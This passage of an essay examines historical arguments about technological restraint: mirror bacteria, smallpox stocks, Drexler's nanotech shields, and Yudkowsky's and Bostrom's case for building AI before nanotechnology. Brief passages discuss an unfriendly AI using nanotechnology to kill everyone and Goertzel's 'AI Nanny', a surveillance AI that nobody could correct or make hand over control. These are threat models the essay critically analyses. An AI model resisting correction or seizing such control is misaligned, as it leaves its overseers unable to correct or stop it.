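Many of life's molecules can take left- or right-handed forms, like gloves, and every known organism uses the same forms. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. No one has made one, but in December 2024 *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues) asked scientists not to try. Antibodies and antibiotics might not work against such a bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria might not recognise it. According to *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse), an accompanying 300-page technical report said that mirror organisms could spread worldwide, cause fatal infections in people and drive vulnerable species to extinction.

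Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells herself. She and the other signatories of the warning did not ask for a sample to study first, because they could reason from what biologists already know about immunity and ecology. A living sample would have helped defenders little, because even an excellent drug for infected people could not protect the world's crops and wildlife.

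Restraint also meant giving up little. The ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024). Most of the expected benefits come from individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. In *Risks of mirror bacteria*, the same institute recommends continuing research on these molecules because it does not directly enable anyone to create the bacteria.

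Researchers have heeded the warning so far. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no group known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. The July 2026 policy bars the use of American federal money to create one. But a United Nations scientific board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing, as researchers build more of its parts for other reasons. Several signatories argued in Think Global Health that lasting policy should replace voluntary restraint, because it would be hard to stop a determined person once the technology was ready. Scientists disagree about whether a ban now would be premature.

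Defensive work can go on without a mirror organism. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a possible way to detect mirror life. This could be important because ordinary genetic tests use natural enzymes, which cannot copy mirror DNA. Filters and ultraviolet light should work on mirror bacteria much as they do on other bacteria.

Mirror life was an easy technology to give up, since no army or industry backed it and no rival was thought to be close to building it. Restraint will be harder where people expect large profits or fear an enemy.

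### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. The last person to die of it, in 1978, was Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Only two declared stocks of the virus remain, at the CDC in Atlanta and at the Vector institute in Siberia. In 1996, the World Health Organization's member states agreed to destroy them by June 1999, but they have kept postponing the date.

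The reasons for keeping the smallpox virus are better than those for most of the work described above. The Soviet Union made smallpox into a weapon, so other samples may exist. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a government storeroom in Bethesda, Maryland. Most people born since the 1970s have never had the vaccine. Researchers cannot test a smallpox drug on patients, because there are none. The Institute of Medicine advised in 2009 that researchers still needed the live virus to develop drugs, and American regulators have since approved two, tecovirimat in 2018 and brincidofovir in 2021.

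Smallpox research has led to real products, which the bird flu experiments have not, but their value is uncertain. In trials reported in 2024, the smallpox drug tecovirimat did not heal patients with mpox, a related disease, faster than a placebo. The smallpox vaccine matters more, but it is made from a different and much milder virus, and it eradicated smallpox before anyone had sequenced the smallpox virus's genome.

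Destroying the smallpox stocks would prevent an escape from either laboratory, but it would no longer make the virus's extinction permanent. Canadian scientists announced in 2017 that they had assembled horsepox, a close relative, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. This weakens the case for destroying the stocks, because an attacker might not need to steal the virus. It also weakens the case for keeping them, because a government that destroyed its stock could probably make more in an emergency, although the new American policy bans federal funding for re-creating an eradicated agent.

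The smallpox virus stocks are a small state risk, because the chance of an escape adds up each year. Keeping them was easier to justify in 1999, when no drug existed, than it is now that two drugs and a safer vaccine are available. The case for destroying them now seems somewhat stronger, provided that the remaining drug research can use related viruses. But the United States and Russia would each have to trust the other to destroy every vial, because no inspector could prove that none were left. Each therefore has an excuse to keep its own stock, even though vaccine stocks, not virus stocks, would protect people from an attack.

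## Why did some argue for AI before nanotechnology?

From the 1980s, a few technologists worried that nanotechnology could produce machines that copy themselves. Some of them wanted to build superhuman artificial intelligence first as a defense, though neither technology existed yet. Their argument was about the order of inventions, and it could hold even in a world without enemies.

### Grey goo and nanotechnology wars

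The word "nanotechnology" now covers many ordinary products, such as carbon nanotubes. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, distinguishes these from molecular nanotechnology, which would use very small mobile machines called assemblers to bond atoms together. In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler argued that assemblers could make almost anything from common materials, including more assemblers. In his example, a machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would become 68 billion in ten hours.

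One fear was a nanotechnology accident. Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that would eat almost anything, blow about like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. People in the field called this the grey goo problem, though the technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes "global ecophagy" as a more accurate name.

The other fear was war. A state with assemblers could copy existing weapons in vast numbers and with better materials, or release programmable germs, before its rivals had time to respond. Drexler thought such a state might also be harder to resist than a nuclear power, because bombs can only destroy, while tiny machines could spy on people, drug them or kill them selectively. Such a state would also no longer need its people if its machines did all the work.

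### Drexler's active shields

Drexler did not think a ban would work. He argued that ordinary biochemistry leads to assemblers by small, useful steps, so there is no natural place to stop, and that inspectors could not find a hidden laboratory whose products were microscopic. If the democracies gave up the research, a more repressive state would take the lead. He wanted the democracies to stay far enough ahead to proceed cautiously, because "if we felt we might lose the race, we might well panic."

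Drexler expected even the leader to go through a dangerous period, because a destructive replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. He proposed ways to gain time to build defenses. The leader would develop assemblers behind several walls or in space, with built-in counters that stopped them after a fixed number of copies. The public would get limited assemblers that could make houses or computers but not weapons. Researchers would use sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which would burn their contents if anyone tried to break in. The leader might also destroy the records of how it made the first assemblers.

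The time gained would go into building active shields, networks of defensive nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous ones, much as white blood cells attack germs. Drexler cited living things' survival through a billion years of attack by viruses and bacteria as evidence that shields could work. Defenders also know their own ground and can prepare it. He added that if automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than people, one year's lead would equal a million years of design, so his shield relied on advanced AI from the start.

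The argument also relied on a political assumption. Drexler admitted that nobody could predict an open-ended arms race between powers with assemblers. He expected the leader to use its temporary superiority to stop opponents from catching up, so that the shield would only have to defeat whatever an attacker could assemble in secret. He also wanted the leader to avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory. It is hard to see how one country could do both, and a rival that expected to remain permanently inferior would have a reason to strike early.

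Drexler saw part of this problem. He warned that the Soviet Union would learn of a secret programme and might attack while it still could, and he recommended open institutions with a place for Soviet scientists. A later book he co-wrote describes an imagined race between Japan, Europe and the United States. In one of its chapters, Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, military strategists play through the possible wars and are shaken by the results.

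### Joy's objection

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reread Drexler in 1999 and found some of the safeguards naive. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called the shield "extremely dangerous" because nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought shields against dangerous robots and engineered germs would have the same defect, and that none of them could be ready in time.

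Joy overstated the point when he said that nothing could prevent such a failure. Drexler had proposed testing shields in Earthlike environments in space and combining independent designs, so that one mistake would not disable or corrupt them all. But a shield would have to be present everywhere and destroy whatever it classified as a threat, and a test habitat could not contain every harmless organism on Earth. The shield would also have to act so fast that, according to an article at Nanotechnology Now, there would be no time to verify an alarm, and the decision would pass to a computer that might be wrong. No one would have the chance to question a false alarm as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported incoming American missiles.

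Joy instead proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He took the American decision to abandon germ weapons as his model. He recognised that inspection would be harder for technologies with large commercial uses. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and report violations, even at great personal sacrifice.

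The germ weapons precedent only partly supports Joy's case. American research had taught others how to make such weapons, as Joy feared nanotechnology research would. But the Soviet Union expanded its programme while signing the treaty, and Nixon could risk giving up germ weapons because he had nuclear ones. A country that gave up assemblers might have no comparable deterrent against a country that had them.

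Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), by the philosopher Max More, called Joy's proposal unworkable and unethical. More argued that six billion people would never all give up technologies that promised wealth, health and military power. If only the responsible ones did, they would disarm while the rest did not, and billions would go on dying of diseases the research might cure. He preferred to speed up the technologies in open societies and concentrate on protections. He accepted what the inventor Ray Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, or giving up particular hazardous designs, such as replicators that can survive in the wild.

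These are good arguments against expecting a complete and permanent ban. They are weaker against a delay, which can be useful even if some people cheat, as long as the cheaters make slow progress. They also do little to rebut Joy's objection to the shield. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of Joy's critics, shared Joy's doubts about defence but drew a very different conclusion from them.

### The race to beat nanotechnology

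*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) laid out in detail how to create an intelligence greater than any human's, an event Yudkowsky called the Singularity. He proposed a "seed AI", a program that would begin below human ability and repeatedly redesign itself. He wrote that AI was the best candidate for reaching the Singularity and that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to kill everyone, so "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology."

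He worked out the deadline by estimating when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened: nanotechnology in about 2010, AI in 2020, and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, in 2040. Uploading seemed unlikely to arrive 30 years sooner, however much effort went into it. But AI was mostly a matter of software, which money and programmers could speed up, so he aimed to build it by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He hoped to do this by giving away the basic design and letting an industry grow up around it.

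The case for hurrying depended on nanotechnology leading quickly to war. Yudkowsky thought that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that helped keep the Cold War cold, and that nanoweapons lacked them. He considered war more likely and more deadly than a grey goo accident. But he admitted that he had trouble picturing the descent into chaos, because he could not find an account of what nanotechnology could do at each stage. The plan asked people to take a great risk, so this was a serious gap in its first premise, that the threat was real and near.

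He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. One idea was to design space stations in advance, so that a few people could escape soon after the first assemblers appeared. Another was to shorten the dangerous interval by writing a seed AI that could run only on the enormously powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible. He suggested storing knowledge about AI where it might survive a nuclear war, perhaps in Australia.

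In March 1999, Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less," and concluded that he could not be "picky" about what kind of Singularity he accepted. The message survives in a reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999). The figure was for humanity's overall chances, although a nanotechnology war was plainly the main reason for it. A later and apparently ironic essay, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, instead presents it as a forecast of at least a 70% chance of extinction from nanotechnology.

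He said much less about whether people would survive the AI. In October, another list member, Xiaoguang Li, suggested that a vastly superior mind would almost certainly consider humanity insignificant. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: >H: The next 100 months*, answered that he did not know, and that he would not put the probability below 10% or above 60%. He did not say whether he meant the probability of a good outcome or a bad one. On either reading, he accepted at least a 10% chance that the AI would cause a disaster, and perhaps as much as 90%.

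### Room for error

The list member who wrote as den Otter thought AI was more dangerous than nanotechnology, the reverse of Yudkowsky's view. In July, den Otter (1999) wrote in *Re: IA vs. AI* that "nanotech leaves some room for error, while AI doesn't". Den Otter argued that nanoweapons would be fairly stupid tools in the hands of fairly stupid people. Their victims could hide, flee into space or fight back, but nobody could do any of that against a superhuman AI.

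The same message pointed out that Yudkowsky then expected nanotechnology five years before AI, which was ample time for nanotechnology to destroy civilisation if it was as deadly as he believed. This was a fair criticism of the second premise, that the builder can win the race. Yudkowsky's answer was to speed up AI, but that left less time to make it safe, which made the first criticism harder to address.

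In den Otter's plan, a group of people would upload themselves simultaneously and become superhuman together. Yudkowsky replied that somebody would first have to prevent a nanotechnology war for 45 years, hold back AI for 40 years and, for 20 years, stop dictators from uploading themselves. Even by den Otter's more optimistic estimate, the group would have to prevent war for 25 years and hold back AI for 20. The plan would also have saved mainly people who could get into the first group, and den Otter advised anyone serious about survival to get rich.

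Their values differed as much as their forecasts. Den Otter considered any superhuman mind other than one's own an unacceptable threat. Yudkowsky had openly said that his first allegiance was not to humanity, so he did not necessarily consider a future that belonged to machines a failure. Still, the point about room for error doesn't depend on den Otter's selfishness. People can recover from a limited disaster and learn from it, but if a failed AI would leave no survivors, its makers have to succeed the first time.

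### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

By 2001, Yudkowsky no longer wanted just any superhuman AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to build one that would behave in ways people recognise as benevolent. He still believed AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but he called that comparison "logically beside the point". He thought the important question was which success would help more with the other problem. A friendly AI could work on defences against nanomachines and refuse to design weapons, whereas safe nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe.

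Developing nanotechnology first might even do harm, because it would provide enormous computing power, which makes AI easier to build but doesn't make it easier to build a friendly one. Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Re: Paradox*, a mailing-list message from that January, that anyone with such a computer could create AI by brute force, without knowledge or wisdom. For the same reason, he did not think delaying work on friendly AI would make it safer. If computers kept improving in the meantime, less careful people would become able to build their own AI.

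The message also gave humanity's probability of survival as a product:

P(AI comes first) × P(friendly AI is possible) × P(the first builders succeed in making it friendly)

Suppose these are 50%, 80% and 50%, so that the chance of survival is 20%. If a crash effort raises the first to 80% but haste lowers the last to 30%, the chance falls to 19.2%. So even under Yudkowsky's formula, racing helps only if it doesn't make the builders much more careless. The formula also gives no chance of survival if nanotechnology comes first, because every way of developing it that he could see ended in a short war. If people had a reasonable chance of surviving nanotechnology, the benefit of racing would be smaller still.

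In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming effort of making it intelligent, so a careful project could keep pace with a careless one. He also opposed regulation because he expected legislators to enforce rules that sounded reassuring but did not work.

Yudkowsky gave up this confidence within a few years. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes realising that he had failed to revise his beliefs for six years and had to stop and admit, "I'm not ready."

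In a chapter for a 2008 book on global risks, Yudkowsky still argued that friendly AI should come before nanotechnology, other things being equal, for the reason he had given in 2001, but he dropped the deadline. He also doubted that Drexler's shields could arrive in time, because attack usually takes less sophistication than defence. Guns, for example, preceded bulletproof vests by centuries. Although he had begun by treating AI as the way to escape nanotechnology, he spent most of the chapter warning about AI itself. He wrote that an unfriendly AI could invent nanotechnology and use it to rearrange the solar system, killing everyone.

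### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom reached a similar view by a shorter route. His 2002 paper on existential risks had already favoured an early superintelligence, partly as a defence against nanomachines. A year later, Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the argument in a single paragraph, which has these steps:

1. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody is likely to develop it sooner or later, so people will probably have to take that gamble one day in any case.
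2. Once it exists, it could reduce or eliminate other dangers, including the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism.
3. Nanotechnology would not do the same for superintelligence. If it came first, people would face its dangers and then, if they survived, those of superintelligence too.
4. The total risk is therefore lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible."

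This argument is attractive because, as in the model with two technologies, it can hold even if superintelligence is no safer than nanotechnology, as long as waiting would not make superintelligence safer.

Bostrom called it only probable that superintelligence would eventually be built, but he assumed it in the rest of his argument. If people had even a moderate chance of avoiding superintelligence for good, the comparison should include that chance.

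The second step holds only for a superintelligence with the right goals. Bostrom said this too, and warned that its makers might make a mistake or might build it to serve only themselves. He also expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop advanced nanotechnology and weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power. If superintelligence came first, nanotechnology would therefore soon follow, under the control of the superintelligence or of whoever controlled it. This order is safer only if they can be trusted.

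The argument is weakest at its last step, because developing AI before nanotechnology does not require developing it soon. People could get the same order by slowing nanotechnology down. "With great care" also conflicts with "as soon as possible" whenever care takes time. Bostrom did not say how much speed he would give up for more care, so people who wanted to hurry and people who wanted to wait could both have quoted his conclusion.

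Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence still held that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, since it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology and not the other way round. But the book added that superintelligence itself would probably be less dangerous if it arrived later, because researchers would have had more time to learn how to control it. On this view, delaying nanotechnology is a better way of putting AI first than hurrying AI. Bostrom also thought that the dangers of simply waiting were fairly low, so the book gave much less support to developing AI quickly than his 2003 paper had.

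### Nanotechnology first, under one programme

Others thought that nanotechnology could safely come first if states did not compete to build it. In the 2000s, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American research group, argued for a single international programme. It would develop the technology before rivals could start a race, then distribute small factories designed not to make weapons or unrestricted copies of themselves. Widespread access to cheap goods would give other countries less reason to start their own programmes.

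Joint development answers the security dilemma better than Drexler's plan for a democratic lead. Drexler had considered sharing the work with the Soviet bloc, and observed that it would need no more intrusive contact than verifying a ban, since either would put each side's experts in the other's laboratories. But he thought equal knowledge would not make the world stable if either side could still win by striking first. A joint programme would have to produce a working defence as well as a balance of power, so it would still face Joy's objection to shields. It would also provide the powerful computers that Yudkowsky feared.

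### Better minds before artificial ones

Another proposal was to make human minds more capable before building artificial ones. The most ambitious version is whole brain emulation, scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Its main advantage is that a good copy would start with human motives, so nobody would have to specify them in a program. Emulated researchers might also work much faster than living ones, and so get more AI research done before anyone built it.

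A brain emulation would have human motives, which are not always reassuring. Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that people abuse power because evolution rewarded ancestors who did, and that a designed mind need not share that tendency. An emulated dictator would still have it. In 1999 he had also argued that any technology able to upload a person would have been able to destroy the planet or build an AI at least five years earlier. If so, brain emulation could not arrive in time to protect anyone from nanotechnology.

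Bostrom raised two further difficulties with developing emulation first in his 2014 book. Research on emulation might reveal just enough about the brain for someone to build an AI that copied the brain's methods but not its motives, which could be more dangerous than either a faithful copy or an AI designed from scratch. Emulation would also probably be followed by AI anyway, so people would have to survive two transitions instead of one. Developing emulation first would therefore make sense only if it made the second transition much safer. If emulation had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and lowered the later risk from AI from 30% to 20%, the two together would be slightly more dangerous than AI alone.

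Biological enhancement, such as genetic selection, avoids some of these problems because it changes people gradually and leaves them human. It might help with AI safety in particular, since developers who cannot risk a failed trial have to rely on foresight. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky agreed that smarter people would find it easier to make AI friendly, but doubted that anyone could achieve enhancement early enough. Children take two decades to grow up. Even in his optimistic 1999 plan, the first people whose brains had been modified in childhood would not have been contributing until 2030, ten years after he expected AI to arrive without any special effort.

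### An AI to hold everything else back

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that people might build a limited "AI Nanny" whose main purpose would be to prevent the development of dangerous technologies, including nanoweapons and more powerful AI. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and have access to a worldwide surveillance system and a large force of robots. Its design would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. It would also work to abolish disease and scarcity.

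Goertzel's proposal for an AI Nanny addresses the shortage of preparation time. Bostrom's 2003 argument required the first superintelligence to be safe enough to trust with the future, whereas the Nanny would only have to keep the world stable while people worked out what to build next. It would also deal with both accidental replicators and secret weapons laboratories. Drexler's shield was never a very convincing answer to the laboratories.

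A machine that can police the whole world and resist everyone who wants to escape it is already powerful enough to do terrible harm. Its makers would have to specify which technologies count as dangerous, what force it may use and when it should listen to objections, and an error in any of these could be very hard to correct. They would also have to be sure that it stayed limited, which is most of the problem Yudkowsky had found he was not ready to solve. The surveillance would be dangerous even if the AI worked perfectly, because whoever instructed it would have the kind of control over people that Drexler feared from an oppressive state. In *Defend Against Physical Threats*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, has since proposed "multipolar active shields", a name that implies spreading the defence among many holders.

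Unlike the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up, Goertzel's plan had a deadline. His Nanny would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. But if the Nanny had the power to enforce its rules on everyone else, nobody could make it meet that deadline.

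## How did the forecasts about nanotechnology turn out?

Nobody has built an assembler or fought a war with nanomachines. Technologists in the 1990s expected assemblers by about 2015, and Yudkowsky thought a war would soon follow.

In Wired magazine in 1993, Drexler extended the trend in miniaturisation and concluded that computing devices would shrink to molecular size around 2015, according to a collection of predictions at Elon University. Yudkowsky cites a 1995 Wired article that gave 2015 as Drexler's date for nanotechnology itself.

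Yudkowsky started from expert guesses like this one and adjusted them for later news. He called his dates "Current Rate No Singularity". Each date assumed that nobody intervened, that work continued at the existing pace, and that none of the other technologies on his list came first to help. His March 1999 message was about war, which would need weapons as well as assemblers, but its dates were hardly any later, so he allowed little time between assemblers and weapons.

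| Forecast | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1993: computing devices of molecular size | Around 2015 | Only in laboratories |
| Drexler, 1995: nanotechnology | 2015 | No assembler |
| Yudkowsky, 1999–2000: nanotechnology | 95% chance between 2002 and 2020, 65% between 2007 and 2015; median 2012, later moved to 2010 or earlier | No assembler |
| Yudkowsky, March 1999: nanotechnology war | Before 2015, at the earliest 2003 | No such war |
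| Yudkowsky, 1999–2000: AI, without special effort | 2020 | Capable general-purpose AI in the early 2020s, but no superintelligence yet |
| Yudkowsky, March 1999: his own AI project | 2006 at the earliest | Never completed |
| Drexler, 2015: no nanofactories within ten years | 2025 | Correct |

The conditions Yudkowsky attached to his dates do not explain why they were too early, because no AI before 2020 was powerful enough to change the pace of nanotechnology. His range left at most a 5% chance that nanotechnology would arrive after 2020. After reports of breakthroughs and massive new investment, he wrongly moved the median even earlier.

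His date for AI was much more accurate, though partly by luck. He thought building a mind would take a tremendous amount of original design, and he rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Today's leading systems come from fairly simple training methods combined with enormous amounts of data and computing power.

### Could assemblers work?

Scientists never agreed on whether assemblers were possible. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* reports the objections Smalley was already making in 1997. He argued that an assembler's fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to place a single atom and too sticky to let go of it. A reaction also depends on 10 or 20 nearby atoms, each able to move in three directions,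 so the machine might have to control 60 movements at once.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the two men's 2003 exchange of letters. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would hold reactive molecules in position and let them react, much as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water and cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology needs.

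Drexler answered that his factories would not contain enzymes either. Conveyors would carry molecules through a dry machine, and exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley thought pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the list of reliable reactions would be "very, very short".

Each man had an interest in the outcome. Smalley was a leading advocate of public funding for nanoscience and thought frightening speculation threatened that funding. Drexler argued in the letters for building the technology first, writing that in a competitive world, failure to develop it would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

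Congress had outside experts review the question, and they reported in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories would be. They recommended experiments. A report by Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, although it discussed the subject on only two pages.

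The American government did spend heavily on nanotechnology, providing more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 budget. The Foresight Institute traces the idea of machines that direct chemical reactions to the physicist Richard Feynman and says it helped launch the spending. But Open Philanthropy found no focused programme for manufacturing with atomic precision. Yudkowsky had treated investment in nanotechnology as a sign that assemblers were near, but little of the money was for assemblers.

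Drexler blamed the slow progress on disagreement about whether the technology was feasible and how to develop it. The physicist Richard Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science, though he also thought that $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. That would have been about 1% of the American nanotechnology budget, so lack of money probably slowed progress too. Recent experiments suggest that Jones was also right about the difficulty.

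### Placing atoms in 2026

Some of the most advanced experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two long-standing advocates of assemblers. The company uses a kind of inverted microscope. Tall molecules stand on a silicon surface, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers remove the iodine with a voltage, press a flat silicon chip against the exposed carbon and pull the chip away. If the right bond breaks, the carbon stays on the chip.

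*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X and joining pairs into four-atom chains. Between 84% and 97% of attempts succeeded, depending on the step. The work was done in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero, and each carbon pair came from a fresh molecule.

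The same kind of molecule was much less reliable on bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that it left its carbon behind in only about 54% of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then designed a molecule to remove silicon. They replaced a germanium atom with carbon, so that the molecule would hold its own carbon pair more tightly, and shortened its legs. The new molecule removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero.

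These experiments count against Smalley's strongest claim. The tools are not enzymes, they work without liquid, and they use the simple pushing and pulling that he thought too clumsy. But his prediction that the list of reactions would be very short still looks reasonable, because the researchers mainly add carbon and remove silicon or hydrogen.

They are also very far from Drexler's factory, in which each device would perform more than a million operations a second. If each step has a 93% chance of success, nine steps will all succeed about half the time, and 100 steps only about once in 1,400 tries. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that a basic self-copying machine would need at least 70 million atoms. Placing two at a time would take 35 million steps. For an even chance of finishing without a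 mistake, the error rate could be no more than about one in 50 million steps. This calculation does not prove that an assembler is impossible, because a real machine might tolerate or correct some errors, and Blue and colleagues have already removed stray silicon atoms.

Drexler preferred to start with biological molecules. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, he proposed a kind of 3D printer that would assemble itself in solution and build objects from biological parts. Engineers would use these printers to make more capable machines, and eventually factories that work without liquid.

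Nobody has built that printer, but protein design has advanced much further than assemblers have. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for designing proteins unlike any in nature. Researchers have designed proteins that fit together like an axle and a rotor, although only random molecular motion turns them. AI programs now do much of the design work, which is speeding up one of the routes to nanotechnology.

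### How the threat changed

Freitas made the first careful estimate of how fast grey goo could spread. If heat were no obstacle, machines that started out scattered around the world and copied themselves about every 100 seconds could consume all living matter in roughly two hours. But taking apart and rebuilding so much matter would release a lot of heat. Machines that spread slowly enough to add only about 4°C to global warming would need about 20 months. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect.

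Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would give early warning in every case he examined. McCluskey objected that the machines might find ways to spread without the heat slowing them down. A warning would also be little use unless somebody had a defence ready. Freitas thought a defence was feasible and wanted an immediate international moratorium on experiments with machines that could feed and copy themselves in the wild.

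In 2004, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturing did not need free-roaming self-copying machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes their paper, which proposed factories that could make other factories but whose parts could not move about, live off natural resources or evolve. A grey goo machine would have to travel, protect itself, carry its own blueprints, digest whatever it found and turn it into copies. Nobody was likely to combine all those abilities by accident, but somebody might do so deliberately, so Phoenix and Drexler wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-copying machine.

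Drexler's position changed greatly after 1986, when he warned that the world could not risk certain accidents with replicating assemblers. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that the fear of runaway machines had distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition. In 2015 he said that grey goo had nothing to do with the factories he envisaged, and that dangerous products would have to be made on purpose.

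The change weakened the sixth premise, that no safer means would be enough, but it did not refute the argument for hurrying AI, because Yudkowsky had always thought war more likely than an accident. Factories limited to harmless products, which Drexler still recommended in 2015, would reduce the danger from criminals and careless owners, but not from a hostile state that built its own unrestricted factories.

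### AI came first

AI arrived before molecular nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had wanted, but this is poor evidence that hurrying AI was right. Nanotechnology was so far behind that AI could have taken years longer and still come first. By Yudkowsky's own rule, the value of an action depends on how much it changes the probabilities of different futures, and hurrying AI would have barely changed the probability that it came first. The order also doesn't show that AI can protect people from nanoweapons, because no nanoweapons exist.

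If his plan had worked, it would have produced a superhuman AI by 2010, before anybody knew how to make one safe. The AI was meant to defend against a kind of nanotechnology that still does not exist. In the model with two technologies, rushing to build the defensive technology when the threat was overestimated cut the chance of survival from 78% to 60%.

Yudkowsky could have set a less demanding deadline and watched for signs that nanotechnology was getting close. The experts Open Philanthropy consulted in 2015 thought a sudden leap in dangerous abilities would be extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless it came from a secret crash programme. Den Otter had also told him early on, in reply to the March 1999 message, that he was overestimating the danger.

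Some evidence suggests that the fear of nanotechnology sped up plans for AI. Yudkowsky chose his target of 2005 to 2010 so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology, and his plan called for a Singularity Institute, which opened in July 2000. That October, the institute guessed that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It never built such an AI, and within a few years it was concentrating on how to make AI safe.

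The argument's indirect influence may have been greater. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, partly by interesting people in it and helping the AI company DeepMind get funding. If so, Yudkowsky's institute, which began partly as a defence against nanotechnology, helped start the present AI race. But by the time DeepMind was founded in 2010, Yudkowsky had been warning about AI itself for years, so the fear of nanotechnology was at most a remote cause. The argument seems to have done little direct harm, mainly because the people who made it lacked the means to act on it.

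### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Someone might still argue that even a minute chance of a nanotechnology disaster justified hurrying AI, because so much was at stake. Bostrom has estimated that at least 10^52 people could live in the future. If hurrying AI had a one in 10^40 chance of saving them all, the expected gain would be a trillion lives. An effective charity might spend roughly $3,000 to save a life, and at that rate it would be worth paying $3 quadrillion for that chance.

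The same multiplication could justify any race, including a race to build nanotechnology before AI. It also leaves out the chance that hurrying AI would itself cause extinction, with the loss of the same 10^52 lives. Since the number of lives is the same on both sides, the decision depends on whether hurrying is more likely to prevent extinction or to cause it, and nobody can estimate either probability to within one part in 10^40.

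In 1999, Yudkowsky thought that disaster was likely, so he did not argue this way. His plan also included the sensible rule that this kind of calculation is the wrong way to make the decision if small changes in the assumptions would change the advice.

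## Do the arguments for building AI to counter AI rest on true premises?

After the fear of nanomachines faded, people kept arguing for building AI early as protection, but now mostly against other AI. They worried that otherwise a careless company or a hostile government would build it first, or that the first AI would have goals of its own. Yudkowsky lacked the means to carry out his 1999 plan, but some of the people making the newer arguments run the world's leading AI companies.

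### Four arguments

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015.

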